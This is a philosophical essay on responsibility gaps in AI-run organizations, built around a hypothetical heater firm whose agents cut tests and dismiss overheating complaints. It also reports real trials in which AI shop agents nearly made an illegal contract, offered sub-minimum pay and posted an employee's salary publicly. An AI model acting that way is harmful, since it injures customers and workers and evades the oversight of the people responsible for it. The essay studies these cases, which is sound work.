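# Whether a few human members close the responsibility gaps of an AI-run organization

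## What is a responsibility gap, and how could an AI-run organization have one?

A responsibility gap occurs when a harm seems to call for holding someone responsible, but no one meets the conditions for being responsible. The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term in 2004, arguing that people can't predict and control learning machines to the degree that responsibility requires. Philosophers have since written about responsibility gaps involving driverless cars, autonomous weapons, governments and companies.

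In a mostly-AI organization, AI agents fill most roles and make most decisions, alongside a few human members. (An AI agent is a program that pursues a task over many steps, using tools such as email or a payment card.) If such an organization injures somebody, people will ask who is to blame. A common remedy is to appoint a person in advance as a director, reviewer or contact, so that there is someone to answer for the harm. Whether that helps depends on what the human members add.

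### Responsibility and its conditions

Being morally responsible for something takes more than causing it. A cat that knocks a vase off a shelf and breaks it has caused the damage, but nobody thinks it did wrong. A guest who throws the vase in a temper is morally responsible for breaking it. This means that the act counts as his and that it is fitting for others to respond to him because of it. When the act is wrong, the usual response is blame, which is resentment or condemnation directed at a person for what they did.

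Most accounts of responsibility set at least two conditions. One, the control condition, requires that the agent had suitable control over what it did. A passenger who falls onto a stranger when the bus brakes hard did not control the fall, so it would be unfair to blame him for breaking her glasses. The relevant control can also come earlier than the harm. A driver who falls asleep at the wheel has no control at the moment of the crash, but she did control the decision to set off after a night without sleep.

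The knowledge condition requires that the agent knew, or should have known, what it was doing and risking. A host who serves peanuts to an allergic guest has an excuse if the guest never mentioned the allergy, but a much weaker one if he told her last week and she forgot.

A responsibility gap requires both a strong and plausibly justified sense that responsibility for a harm belongs somewhere and a failure to find enough of it. Many harms leave no gap. Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, gives the example of a storm that destroys a house after everyone has taken all reasonable precautions. The owner may long for someone to hold responsible, but nobody in the debate thinks that longing is reasonable.

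### The heater firm

Imagine a firm that makes electric room heaters. It has 58 AI agents and three people.

Ana is the registered director, and regulators write to her. She could formally overrule any decision, but in practice she has no veto because nothing in the firm's daily work waits for her consent. Ben reviews the decisions that the agents flag and approves 400 a day, which gives him 72 seconds for each over eight hours. Chloe sets the aims for each product and can halt a product line.

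The agents choose a cheaper thermostat, which meets the specification. They shorten the test plan, dropping checks that earlier models had always passed. They attribute the first complaints of overheating to misuse, since some customers do dry laundry on their heaters. Then a thermostat sticks, and the heater burns two tenants in a rented flat. An investigator who examines each step separately finds nothing seriously wrong. Manufacturers often change parts and trim tests. The danger came from the combination, and no member of the firm, human or AI, had considered the steps together.

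Da Silva thinks well of a test from the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich that can distinguish a responsibility gap from bad luck, like the storm. There is a gap if something with at least a minimal capacity for action did the thing, no one is responsible for it, and a human being who had done the same would have been responsible. The third condition is easy to check here, since few people would hesitate to blame a sole trader who fitted the cheaper part, skipped the tests and dismissed the complaints. The first also seems to be met, since purchasing and testing are actions in a way that weather is not. Whether this is a gap therefore depends on the second condition, that no person or organization is responsible.

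The two conditions give each of the three people a possible excuse. Ana can point to her lack of control. Ben had a say over what reached him, but it is hard to know what he should have noticed in 72 seconds. Chloe had the most control of the three, and her only excuse is that nothing prompted her to use it. Blaming the agents would presuppose that they have moral grasp, the ability to understand moral considerations and be moved by them, and it is far from clear that they do.

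A gap can remain even if these pleas only partly succeed. On Da Silva's account, the gap is a mismatch between how much responsibility seems due and how much anyone can fairly bear. Ben and Chloe might each deserve a mild reproach, but even together these would fall well short of what serious burns seem to call for.

### What may be missing

The injured tenants could want several different things from the firm, and each can be missing separately.

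A culpability gap exists when no one deserves blame for the harm. A retribution gap, which the legal philosopher John Danaher described in 2016, exists when people want someone punished but no one is an appropriate target. Unlike a culpability gap, it depends on public feeling. If the heater had only scorched a carpet, blame might be just as hard to place, but nobody would be calling for a prosecution. An answerability gap exists when no one can properly be asked to explain and justify the conduct that led to the harm. Answering does not require guilt, since a surgeon can owe a family an explanation for a death that was nobody's fault.

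A court may order a manufacturer to compensate the tenants under rules that require no finding of fault, but that order would not settle who, if anyone, is to blame.

In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue that the responsibility gap is a set of at least four connected problems, whose causes are partly technical and partly organizational, legal or social.

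| Gap | What is at stake | Their example | In the heater firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Blame for wrongdoing, resting on intention, knowledge or control | A crash with an automated driving system that nobody could individually predict or prevent | No one deserves blame for the burns |
| Moral accountability | People's duty to explain their reasons and actions to one another | A doctor who cannot explain an AI-assisted diagnosis to her patient | Ben cannot tell the tenants why the agents cut the tests |
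| Public accountability | The duty of public agents to explain themselves to a public forum | A government that relies on private AI systems for its decisions | Arises if, say, a housing authority bought the heaters on an AI system's advice |
| Active responsibility | The duty to pursue shared goals and prevent harm | Engineers or managers who look only at the technical benefits of AI | Chloe might treat safety as the agents' business |

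The answerability gap covers roughly the two accountability rows. The retribution gap has no row of its own, although Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, following Danaher, warn that a culpability gap may increase the desire for a scapegoat. Active responsibility differs from the others because it concerns what people notice and do before anything goes wrong. A failure there can help produce the other gaps. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also expect an effect in the other direction, since people who can legitimately escape blame have less incentive to strive for safety.

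Da Silva doubts that the four gaps belong under one heading, because a remedy for one can leave another untouched. Rules that force AI systems to be explainable, for example, might improve public accountability but do nothing about culpability. The heater firm supports his point. If Ana had a complete and readable log of every decision, she could tell the tenants exactly how the faulty heater reached their flat. But the log might also make it clearer that nobody deserves the blame.

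### The firm as a candidate

Besides its individual members, the firm itself might be to blame, as many people felt about the company whose ferry sank in the English Channel in 1987. Blaming the firm relies on the idea of a group agent, an organized collective that has its own aims and judgements and acts on them. A committee with a settled way of reaching decisions may be a group agent, unlike a queue at a bus stop.

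A case from the philosopher Philip Pettit, retold by Da Silva, shows how a group can hold a judgement that its members do not. Three committee members at an employee-owned firm must decide whether to cut pay to fund safety measures. They will make the cut only if a majority says yes on each of three issues. Suppose the issues are whether the danger is serious, whether the measures would work and whether the staff can bear the loss.

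| | Serious danger? | Measures work? | Loss bearable? | Own view of the pay cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First member | No | Yes | Yes | Against |
| Second member | Yes | No | Yes | Against |
| Third member | Yes | Yes | No | Against |
| Committee | Yes | Yes | Yes | For |

Each issue passes by two votes to one, so the procedure approves the pay cut, even though every member can truthfully tell the angry staff, "I opposed it." In the heater firm, "this heater is fit to sell" could also be a verdict produced by a procedure, from narrower answers about parts, tests and complaints. If the firm is a group agent, it is a mixed group, with both humans and AI agents as members. But a group can have judgements without being able to deserve blame for them, and whether Ana, Ben and Chloe could supply what the firm would otherwise lack is a separate question.

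### Closing a gap and relocating it

A proposed remedy for a responsibility gap may either close the gap or only relocate it. It closes the gap if it makes some person or organization merit the missing response. It relocates the gap if it directs the response at someone who does not merit it, or moves the missing responsibility elsewhere.

Suppose a child goes missing for an hour on a school trip because six teachers each thought another was counting heads. If the head teacher picks one of the six at random and disciplines her, the parents have someone to blame, but she is no more responsible than the other five, so the gap remains. If the school instead puts one teacher in charge of the count on the next trip, with a list and the authority to hold the bus, she would be at fault if a child went missing through her carelessness. This closes the gap for future trips, but not for the trip that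 already happened.

In the heater firm, prosecuting Ana because she is the person named in the register would relocate the gap. Blaming whoever designed the firm might also relocate it, if that person could no more have foreseen the sequence of thermostat, tests and complaints than Ben could. Cutting Ben's load to twenty decisions a day and giving him the test records and the power to refuse looks more like closing the gap, because if he then approved a bad part, he would deserve considerable blame.

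Ana's position also has a use that falls short of either. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) calls an entity "addressable" if others can identify it, communicate with it and subject it to consequences. Registration, designated agents and a headquarters make a company addressable. With Ana in place, the tenants at least know where to write, though she may not be able to give them a proper answer.

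### AI agents already in charge

AI agents now hold most of the decision-making roles in some small businesses, though so far only in supervised experiments. *Project Vend* (2025) documents a trial by the AI developer Anthropic, which in the second phase let agents run a shop for its own staff. An agent named Claudius was the shopkeeper, another named Seymour Cash acted as chief executive, and a third designed merchandise. People could see much of what happened because customers and agents talked on the company's internal messaging system. They could also stop any purchase, since Claudius had no means of payment and had to buy through a human.

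Other mistakes were caught more by luck. Claudius and Seymour Cash, the AI chief executive, were both ready to fix a price for onions to be bought in January, until a staff member told them that a 1958 federal law bans such contracts. Claudius also offered someone $10 an hour to guard the fridge, well under California's minimum wage, and backed down when a colleague objected. Seymour Cash was not much of a check. It approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and Anthropic observes that it shared many of Claudius's blind spots, as expected of two agents running on the same model. Similarly, 58 agents who review one another's work may provide fewer than 58 independent checks.

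Andon Labs, Anthropic's partner in that trial, went further in April 2026 with Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco under an AI manager named Luna. According to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), the lab gave Luna $100,000, a corporate card and charge of two human employees. Fortune (2026) reported that one of the founders describes the lab's approach as having zero human "decision-makers". In August the lab announced that the shop had dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. But *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) found that people were more involved in the decision than the headlines implied. Luna had written an attendance policy and lost track of it. The lab told Luna to search its memory for the rules and assess the worker. Luna then recommended dismissal, and people at the lab reviewed the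 recommendation and carried it out. The lab is also the workers' formal employer.

The people behind Andon Market can see and stop far more than Ana or Ben can. The founders say they monitor every interaction. According to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026), an automatic system compares Luna's behaviour with its instructions and alerts the lab to broken rules, and staff can step in by message. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* describes several lapses that still occurred, including Luna posting an employee's salary in a public channel. But if the dismissal had been unjust, the worker would have known exactly whom to confront, and those people would have had enough knowledge and control to be fairly blamed. This is true even though Luna wrote in *On Running a Real Business*, a post on the shop's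 blog, "If this store fails, it's my failure". The lab does not expect its safeguards to last. It predicted in its launch announcement, quoted by Blooloop, that humans "will not be able to stay in the loop".

AI systems have also reached boardrooms, in a more limited role. Bana and Julka (2026), in *The rise of AI board members*, report that Kazakhstan gave an AI system a voting seat on the board of its sovereign wealth fund in 2025, while an Abu Dhabi holding company has an AI observer without a vote. Human directors can ignore an observer, and can outvote a single AI member as long as they hold the majority. Most jurisdictions require directors to be natural persons. In the United Kingdom, every company must have at least one director who is an individual, and Ana satisfies this rule by being on the register. She would also owe the firm a director's duty of care, however little of its work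 she sees, and Bana and Julka stress that no director can delegate this duty to an AI system.

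## Do autonomous machines leave no human to blame?

Ana's duty of care as a director determines what she legally owes the firm, but not whether she or anyone else deserves blame for the burns. Philosophers first asked this kind of question about single machines, such as driverless cars and military drones. They gave two early arguments that a machine can do serious harm for which no human is to blame.

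### Machines that learn

People usually divide responsibility for a machine between its operator and its manufacturer. If a man uses a candle properly and burns down his house, he is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, explains this division by who has control. The manual of a more complicated machine describes what it will do, so the operator can handle it as she chooses. The manufacturer thereby passes control to the operator, and responsibility with it.

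Matthias thinks that learning machines upset this arrangement. He imagines a Mars vehicle that photographs the ground it crosses, records how hard each stretch was, and uses these records to choose its route. One day it drives into a hole. The operator gave no command to go there. The programmer can reply that the method was sound, since ground that looks similar usually is similar, and that the vehicle relied on experience it had gathered on Mars. The argument behind the example has four premises and a conclusion:

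1. It is fair to hold a person responsible for what a machine does only if that person had suitable control over it, which includes knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose otherwise.
2. A learning machine changes the rules it acts on while it is operating, in response to its surroundings.
3. As a result, neither its makers nor its operators can predict and control its particular actions well enough to be responsible for them.
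4. In a growing number of cases nobody can make up for this by supervising the machine, because it works too fast or has better information than the supervisor.
5. So there is a growing class of machine actions for which it is unfair to hold anyone responsible.

The argument depends mainly on premise 3, about prediction and control. Matthias supports it with a history of programming. A programmer used to write every line and could find and fix every error. The builder of a neural network instead trains it on examples, and what it learns is spread across many connection strengths that nobody can read item by item. If the system learns by trial and error while in use, its builder has to permit mistakes. Matthias describes a tower with sixteen lifts that must learn to wait at floor 34 during a week-long conference and then unlearn this afterward. If an executive misses a meeting because no lift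 comes for half an hour, the delay may be part of how the system improves.

The heater firm's agents don't have to learn on the job in this way. An AI model can stay fixed after its training and still surprise its makers, because they never wrote its behaviour line by line. Matthias's worry about prediction therefore still applies, but in a weaker form, because people can test a fixed model before they use it.

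An obvious reply is that makers and operators know how often their machines go wrong. Matthias dismisses this in a footnote. He argues that even if 97% of lifts run within 1% of their best performance, that does not guarantee against errors, so it does not help to decide who is responsible for one. Much of the later debate is about whether he was right.

Premise 4, about supervision, is directly relevant to Ben. Matthias observes that if every machine could have a human expert to check it, nobody would need the machine. The heater firm would likewise gain little from its 58 agents if Ben had to repeat their work before approving it.

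### Programmer, commander, machine

Matthias did not think that society could realistically give up learning machines, but Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, concluded that armies should give up at least one kind. He imagines an AI-controlled aircraft that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons and want to surrender. The system does this for a reason, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, and not because of a targeting error. A human pilot who did the same would be charged with war crimes, so Sparrow looks for someone to charge and rejects each candidate.

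The programmer would be at fault if the design was careless. But the makers may have warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong people, in which case the army accepted the risk. Besides, an autonomous machine is one that can make choices its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow compares blaming the programmers to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

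The commanding officer seems a more promising candidate for blame, but Sparrow argues that it is no longer fair to hold the officer responsible once a weapon is autonomous enough. An officer who orders long-range artillery fire is responsible when shells land off target, and Sparrow grants that the same would be true of autonomous weapons if their autonomy were only a kind of inaccuracy. He thinks it is more than that because the weapon selects its own targets, and the officer's orders influence the selection without determining it.

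The remaining candidate for blame is the machine itself. Sparrow holds that being morally responsible for a crime means being a fitting subject of punishment, and that punishment must make its subject suffer. The suffering must also matter morally, so that people who punished an innocent machine would feel they had seriously wronged it. He doubts that any machine will meet this standard in the foreseeable future.

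Sparrow holds that a war can be just only if someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths in it, so he concludes that using the weapon is wrong if nobody is responsible. No such rule governs the sale of heaters. Even if the same process of elimination showed that none of Ana, Ben, Chloe and the agents was responsible, it would not follow that running the firm is wrong.

Sparrow's argument depends on the step about the officer, because his critics mostly agree that current machines cannot deserve blame, and careful programmers who gave proper warnings do have a good excuse. Sparrow uses the example of child soldiers to show how an officer could also escape blame. Children make their own decisions, so a commander does not control them as he controls a gun, but they understand too little to be fully responsible. Sparrow expects machines to fall in the same awkward position between a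 weapon and a responsible adult.

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, uses the same comparison against him. If a child soldier kills civilians, most people would hold the officer who armed the child responsible, although he could not control what the child did next. This is a good reply to the claim that losing control always excuses someone. But the officer is guilty largely because giving a child a gun and sending him to fight is terrible, whatever happens afterwards. Sending out a well-tested machine is not obviously wrong, so we can learn little from the comparison about how much blame its commander would deserve.

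Sparrow also considers requiring a human to approve every attack as a remedy. He expects military pressure to erode this requirement, since combat is becoming too fast for human decisions. Even a pilot who makes the final decision may depend on a computer that sorts radar signals into icons for friend and foe. If the icons are wrong, it is unclear that the pilot is to blame for trusting them. Ben is in much the same position when he approves a thermostat based on an agent's summary.

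### Control over a risk

Many philosophers think that Matthias and Sparrow demand too much control. Sebastian Köhler, Neil Roughley and Hanno Sauer, for instance, argue that everyday ideas of responsibility can handle machines whose behaviour people cannot foresee in detail. A farmer who lets a bull loose in a busy street is to blame if it gores someone, even though he did not know whom it would gore.

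Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, works this reply out with a definition of control. A person controls whether an outcome occurs if there is an order she can give such that:

- if she gave the order, the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations; and
- if she did not give it, the outcome would not occur in any of them.

Suppose a commander sends a drone to patrol a large region and attack legitimate targets, with no further contact. By this definition, she does not control whether it bombs one particular column of soldiers, because the same order might have led it to bomb another target or none if the day had gone slightly differently. But she does control whether there is a drone over the region that may bomb someone, since that depends on whether she gives the order. Himmelreich calls this risk, which she can choose whether to take, a probabilistic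 outcome.

He supports the point with the example of a killer who has two victims at his mercy and starts a machine that kills one of them at random. The killer has no control over which victim dies, but nobody would accept that as a defence.

Unlike the killer, the commander may have good intentions. Himmelreich therefore adds the case of a mountain rescue leader who sends rangers to save an injured climber, knowing that the attempt is dangerous. The climber and one ranger die. The leader wanted everyone to survive, but she still has to answer for her decision to take the risk.

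It may seem odd that the commander is responsible only for a risk, when what people care about is the bombing. Himmelreich points out that three tempting claims cannot all be true:

1. The commander has no control over the particular bombing.
2. Responsibility requires control.
3. The commander is responsible for the particular bombing.

He gives up the claim that she is responsible for the particular bombing. Others keep that claim and drop the requirement of control, for example by holding that people can be responsible for whatever results from an earlier act they did control. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* also drops the requirement, using the case of a driver with epilepsy who knows that she may have a seizure, drives anyway, has one, and injures a cyclist. It argues that she is responsible because she helped cause the injury, made a considered choice and knew the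 danger. The case does not really count against requiring control, because she, like the driver who falls asleep at the wheel, had control when she set off.

These replies deal well with Matthias's footnote on statistics. An operator cannot use an error rate to predict which lift will fail, so it gives her no control over the particular failure, but she can use it to judge how large a risk she is running. Himmelreich adds that nobody needs special expertise to foresee that an autonomous weapon may mistake its target, since human soldiers do so too. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) similarly treats AI as continuous with earlier warfare. Artillery and bombers had already put distance between those who use force and those who suffer it, and on this view AI extends that distance without changing the moral structure of responsibility.

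However, Himmelreich's conclusion covers only commanders who have a real choice about whether to deploy the weapon, and it concerns responsibility in a broad sense that includes having to explain oneself. The rescue leader must answer for the attempt, but she is to blame only if she was negligent or reckless. Himmelreich leaves open when the commander of an autonomous weapon would be blameworthy, and until that is settled, no one can rule out a culpability gap.

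### Partners or instruments

Sven Nyholm suggested in 2018 that we should see a machine such as a self-driving car as collaborating with a human who is in charge, rather than acting alone. The car pursues a goal, but it follows rules, and either a passenger can take over or a company monitors its driving and updates its software. Nyholm compares this to a bank robbery by an adult and a child. The adult plans the robbery and supervises, while the child holds the gun and does most of the work. Few people would think the adult less responsible because he did so little himself.

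Köhler objected in 2020 that supervising something differs from acting together with it. Two strangers who happen to walk side by side are not going for a walk together. On the philosopher Michael Bratman's influential account, people act together only if each intends that they do so, their plans fit together, and they both know all this. A self-driving car can get its passenger home without having any intentions about the two of them.

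Köhler proposes instead that the human uses the machine as an instrument. This can be true even if the machine is an agent in a minimal sense, because people already use agents such as police dogs and guard dogs as instruments. A trainer who sells a badly trained dog is responsible if it attacks someone, and so is a handler who takes a dog into a situation that he should know is too dangerous. Similarly, designers of AI systems have to test them and leave users enough control, and users have to consider what could go wrong.

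This approach answers worries about unpredictability. If nobody could predict what an armed robot would do, using it would be reckless, and the user would be plainly at fault. If tests show that a machine is reliable but cannot rule out every error, using it is an ordinary risk, and whether it is acceptable depends on how likely and how bad the errors are. If the risk was low and everyone took proper care, any resulting harm is an accident for which nobody is, or needs to be, responsible.

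Sparrow's later paper, *Robots and respect*, gives him reason to take the idea of an instrument seriously. In it, he considers whether autonomous weapons fail to respect the enemy's humanity, and finds that the strongest version of this charge depends on whether the robot itself does the killing or is only the means by which its commanders kill. The second description seems natural for a drone that a commander sends on one mission. It fits less well as the machine takes over more of the commander's decisions, including which missions are worth flying.

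### Small faults and large harms

A defender of the responsibility gap can accept most of these replies and agree that someone who deploys a dangerous machine may be at fault for taking a risk. But how much blame that person deserves depends on how big the risk was and whether there were good reasons to take it, so they may deserve far less than the harm seems to call for.

If the driver with epilepsy has seizures every week and hides them from her doctor, she deserves severe blame for the cyclist's injuries. If she has had no seizures for years, her doctor has told her that she may drive, and she forgot one tablet that morning, her fault is slight, even though the cyclist's injuries are the same. As machines become more reliable, the people who deploy them become more like the driver in the second case. Better testing makes disasters rarer, but it also means that these people are less at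 fault when one does occur.

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* concedes something similar. A soldier who shoots the wrong man with a pistol is fully, or almost fully, to blame. If he gives the order to fire because a faulty drone has misidentified the man, most people would hold him less responsible, since the drone supplied the crucial information. The chapter argues that he still bears some responsibility, so there is no gap. But if the gap is a mismatch, as Da Silva holds, some responsibility may not be enough to close it.

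Himmelreich's theory makes the mismatch especially clear. He holds the commander responsible for the risk rather than for the particular bombing, and he does not claim that the outcome affects her responsibility. So a commander whose drone kills surrendering soldiers may be no more responsible than one who gave the same order and whose drone came back without firing. If the order was reasonable, nobody deserves more than a mild rebuke, even though a column of soldiers has died for no good reason.

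Some philosophers would say that bad results increase blame. Many people condemn a drunk driver who kills someone more harshly than one who gets home safely. If these philosophers are right, the mismatch is smaller than it looks. But a drunk driver is seriously at fault whether or not anyone is hurt. It is much harder to believe that forgetting a tablet becomes a grave wrong because a cyclist happened to be passing.

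Critics who doubt that there is a responsibility gap can respond that slight faults often have terrible results, and that people call these accidents. For example, somebody hangs a flowerpot a little carelessly, and it falls and kills a neighbour. Matthias accepts that some losses are nobody's fault. If a technician on Earth steers a vehicle into a hole on Mars because of a sandstorm and a twenty-minute radio delay, society bears the loss. The critics could ask why a drone's mistake should be treated differently.

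The defender can reply that, between the fault and the harm, the drone picks out a target and attacks it, whereas a flowerpot just falls. A human pilot who did what the drone did would be seriously to blame, and Himmelreich himself used this comparison with a human as his test for a responsibility gap. But he admits that the test is too broad, because it also applies to animals. When a carefully trained dog savages a stranger, most people feel sorry for the victim without looking for a missing culprit, even though a man who did the same with his teeth would be guilty of a dreadful assault.

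A better reason to treat AI agents differently from dogs is that AI agents take over decisions that customers have relied on people, and never dogs, to make, such as whether a heater is fit to sell. A safety manager who dismissed reports of overheating would deserve serious blame. When a firm gives her job to an AI agent, customers still depend on that decision, but the person who would have been at fault for getting it wrong is gone. It seems reasonable for them to feel that something is missing. That feeling is harder to dismiss than a wish to blame the weather, but it does not prove that a gap exists, since ordinary companies may also divide a decision among so many employees that none of them is much to blame.

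### Changing the practice, or living with a gap

Daniel Tigard denies that technology creates responsibility gaps at all, and Maximilian Kiener even claims that AI leaves an abundance of responsibility. Tigard's argument rests on a view of what responsibility is, which Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, trace to a 1962 paper by the philosopher Peter Strawson. In Strawson's view, being responsible depends on our practice of holding one another responsible, through attitudes such as resentment and gratitude. This reverses the idea that people are responsible because they have capacities such as control, and that these capacities make it right to resent or blame them.

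Tigard stresses that this practice is flexible and includes several kinds of response, such as blaming and demanding an explanation. New machines may disrupt it, but people can adapt whom they hold responsible and how. On this view, it makes little sense to look for a fixed capacity that everybody turns out to lack.

However, a practice of holding people responsible can be mistaken. Oimann and Tollon imagine that most people start to hold young children morally responsible. This would not make the children responsible. Philosophers who follow Strawson usually reply that a response also has to be fitting. But it is hard to see how the injured tenants could tell whether it is fitting to resent Ben without asking what he could control and what he should have noticed. Tigard is right that the absence of blame does not rule out every other response, but he has not shown that enough blame will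 always be fitting.

Oimann and Tollon classify seven writers and find none who both shares Strawson's view and believes in responsibility gaps. This suggests that the two sides often disagree more about the nature of responsibility than about machines. The disagreement may matter less for the heater firm than it seems, because both sides need some way to distinguish someone who deserves blame from someone who is merely easy to blame.

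Others question whether a responsibility gap would be so bad. Peter Königs argued in 2022 that those who worry about such gaps still need to explain when the gaps occur and why they matter. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, accept Sparrow's framework of just war theory but deny that responsibility is the crucial moral question about autonomous weapons. They argue that using these weapons is morally permissible.

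*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* examines two purposes that blame and punishment might serve. One is prevention, and the chapter argues that a programmer who corrects the system may achieve as much as punishment would. The other is to affirm the victim's worth, which a funeral can also do, even when nobody is responsible for the death.

Neither substitute is quite adequate. A technician can stop the agents from ever combining that thermostat with that test plan again, but someone has to look for the next dangerous combination, and people who expect to be blamed have more reason to look. A funeral honours the dead without acknowledging that anyone wronged them. The tenants survived, and they may want someone to acknowledge that they were wronged.

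Still, the critics are right that a gap is only one consideration. Suppose heaters from AI-run firms burned half as many people as heaters from ordinary firms. Most customers would sensibly choose the safer heater, even if they would have nobody to blame for a burn.

### When agents assign work to other agents

The replies to Matthias and Sparrow rely on a person who decides to use the machine and then supervises it or accepts the risk. In their examples, the commander sends out the drone and the handler brings the dog. The people behind Andon Market fit this description fairly well, since they put Luna in charge of the shop and continue to monitor it. Ana, Ben and Chloe fit it much less well, because they joined a process that was already running.

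| | Control over the risk (Himmelreich) | Supervising partner (Nyholm) | User of an instrument (Köhler) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Very little, because the agents' decisions take effect without her | In name only | No, since she does not direct the agents' work |
| Ben | Some, over the decisions that agents flag | Partly, with 72 seconds for each decision | No, since he checks the work but does not assign it |
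| Chloe | Yes, because she can halt the product line | Yes, if something draws her attention to a problem | To some extent, since the agents pursue aims that she set |

Ana does not meet the second half of Himmelreich's definition, because the heaters would still have gone on sale whatever order she withheld. She could resign, but the firm would presumably register another director and carry on.

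Ben can foresee that he will make mistakes. If one in a thousand of the decisions he approves were dangerous, he would approve two dangerous ones in every five-day week, and knowing this would not help him find them. For the most part, he could avoid this risk only by not doing the job, and the same would be true of anyone who replaced him.

Chloe is the closest thing the firm has to a commander. If she had halted the heater line, nobody would have suffered burns, so she can't claim that the outcome had nothing to do with her. She should have to explain why she let the line run. But she may not deserve much blame, because she had reason to believe that the agents were testing the heaters and reading the complaints. Perhaps she should have asked how they told misuse from a defect. Not asking would be a real fault, but a small one compared with the injuries.

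The way the agents divide up the work further weakens her connection to the harm. Suppose Chloe asks for a cheaper heater by winter. A planning agent turns this into a cost target and passes it to a purchasing agent, which finds the thermostat and reports that it meets the specification. A testing agent reads the report and shortens the test plan. Months later, another agent consults the same report and attributes the complaints to misuse. Chloe gave only one ordinary instruction, and all the others passed between agents.

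None of the models for a responsible human was made for a chain of agents like this one. To match it, the child in Nyholm's robbery would have to recruit a second child, who recruits a third, who chooses a different bank. The adult would still be guilty, but only because his original plan was a crime, and wanting a cheaper heater is not a crime. Köhler's comparison with dogs has a similar problem, since a handler knows which dog he has brought and roughly what it is likely to do, while Chloe may not even know which agents worked on the thermostat.

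Himmelreich's idea of control over a risk still applies to Chloe, but the risk has become the very general one that something will go wrong somewhere in the making of a heater. Himmelreich says he has not settled how improbable a particular harm can be and still count as part of the risk that someone controlled. Every factory manager runs a general risk of this sort, and we do not usually think this alone makes managers seriously blameworthy when a product hurts someone.

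IEET's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* recommends that philosophers make more use of long-standing legal doctrines on people who direct the actions of others to nefarious ends. These could help with a commander who hides behind a robot. They don't help with the heater firm, because nobody there had a nefarious end and no human directed the steps that made the heater dangerous.

An article on AIhub calls the general problem an "accountability vacuum". It says the problem arises partly because no single actor controls every link in the chain and autonomous systems act faster than human overseers can intervene. It also warns that appeals to a system's autonomy can distract from the human decisions behind it, such as how to train it, what to permit it to do and where to deploy it. The warning is fair, but Ana, Ben and Chloe did not make those decisions. The founders decided to hand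 the firm's work to AI agents and may deserve blame if they did so carelessly, but that would be true whether or not the firm had any human members.

The three might still be at fault for joining. If Ben knew when he took the job that nobody could properly check a decision in 72 seconds, he deserves criticism for approving things he has not really checked, and for any extra trust customers placed in the heaters because a person signed them off. But he would deserve the same criticism if no heater had ever caught fire, and he deserves far less blame than a safety manager would for ignoring the complaints.

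## If no one is culpable, can anyone still be punished or made to answer?

The injured tenants might accept that nobody at the heater firm deserves much blame and still want someone punished, or at least want someone to explain why the heater in their flat was dangerous. A human member can satisfy one of these wishes without satisfying the other. If a court jailed Ana, people who wanted punishment would get it, but she still could not explain what went wrong. If Chloe gave the tenants a full and honest account of her decisions, she would have answered to them, and she might deserve no punishment. If Ben had approved the thermostat while watching football, he would deserve plenty of blame, but he could not tell anyone why the agents cut the tests.

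### Wanting someone to suffer for it

Danaher argues in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* that people who suffer harm look for a culprit to punish. People readily see an agent behind events, every human society punishes, and in experiments people will punish a rule-breaker even when they lose something by doing so. They also tend to fit the punishment to how bad the wrong was and how blameworthy the wrongdoer was, rather than to what would deter others. In this they resemble retributivists, who believe that wrongdoers should be punished because they deserve it.

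From this starting point, his argument goes as follows:

1. When an agent causes a morally harmful outcome, people want to blame and punish that agent, or someone they think is responsible for it. Many philosophers believe they are right to.
2. As robots spread, they will cause more of these outcomes.
3. So people will want to punish robots, or the people associated with them, such as manufacturers and programmers.
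4. But neither the robots nor these people will be fitting subjects of punishment.
5. If people want to punish someone and there is no fitting subject, there is a retribution gap.
6. So the spread of robots will create retribution gaps.

In step 4, Danaher accepts that some makers will deserve punishment and claims only that this becomes harder to show as robots do more on their own. But he also holds that punishment fits only people who intended the harm, were reckless about it or were grossly negligent. Chloe never asked how the agents told misuse from a defect. That was ordinary carelessness at worst, so by this standard she could deserve some reproach but no punishment. A human member's small faults may therefore narrow the culpability gap without narrowing the retribution gap.

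Perhaps people could take out their anger on the machine, as the hotel owner in the sitcom *Fawlty Towers* does when he thrashes his broken-down car with a branch. If punishing robots gave people the same satisfaction, their wish to punish would be met. Danaher replies that they would only have tricked themselves into thinking they had found a culprit. He also warns that manufacturers could exploit this by designing robots that attract blame, even when the manufacturers deserve it themselves.

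Another proposal borrows from military law, which can hold commanders responsible for their troops' crimes. The senior managers of a company that releases robots would know in advance that they would be punished for whatever the robots did. Danaher grants that this warning would make managers more careful and make punishing them fairer. However, he cites the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita. The United States executed Yamashita for crimes his troops committed in the Philippines, although communications had broken down and he allegedly knew nothing about the crimes. Many people think the execution was unjust. A more lenient rule would spare people like Yamashita but might again leave nobody to punish. The same choice would arise if the heater firm told Chloe on her first day that she would go to prison for anything the agents did.

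Danaher expects three consequences if retribution gaps become common. People may punish scapegoats, and a firm's human members are obvious candidates. People may also lose trust in the law if courts repeatedly find nobody to punish, and some may turn to vigilantism. Finally, people may become more willing to listen to those who want criminal justice to reduce harm rather than give people what they deserve. Only people who favour retribution will see this last consequence as bad.

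### Does the wish create a claim?

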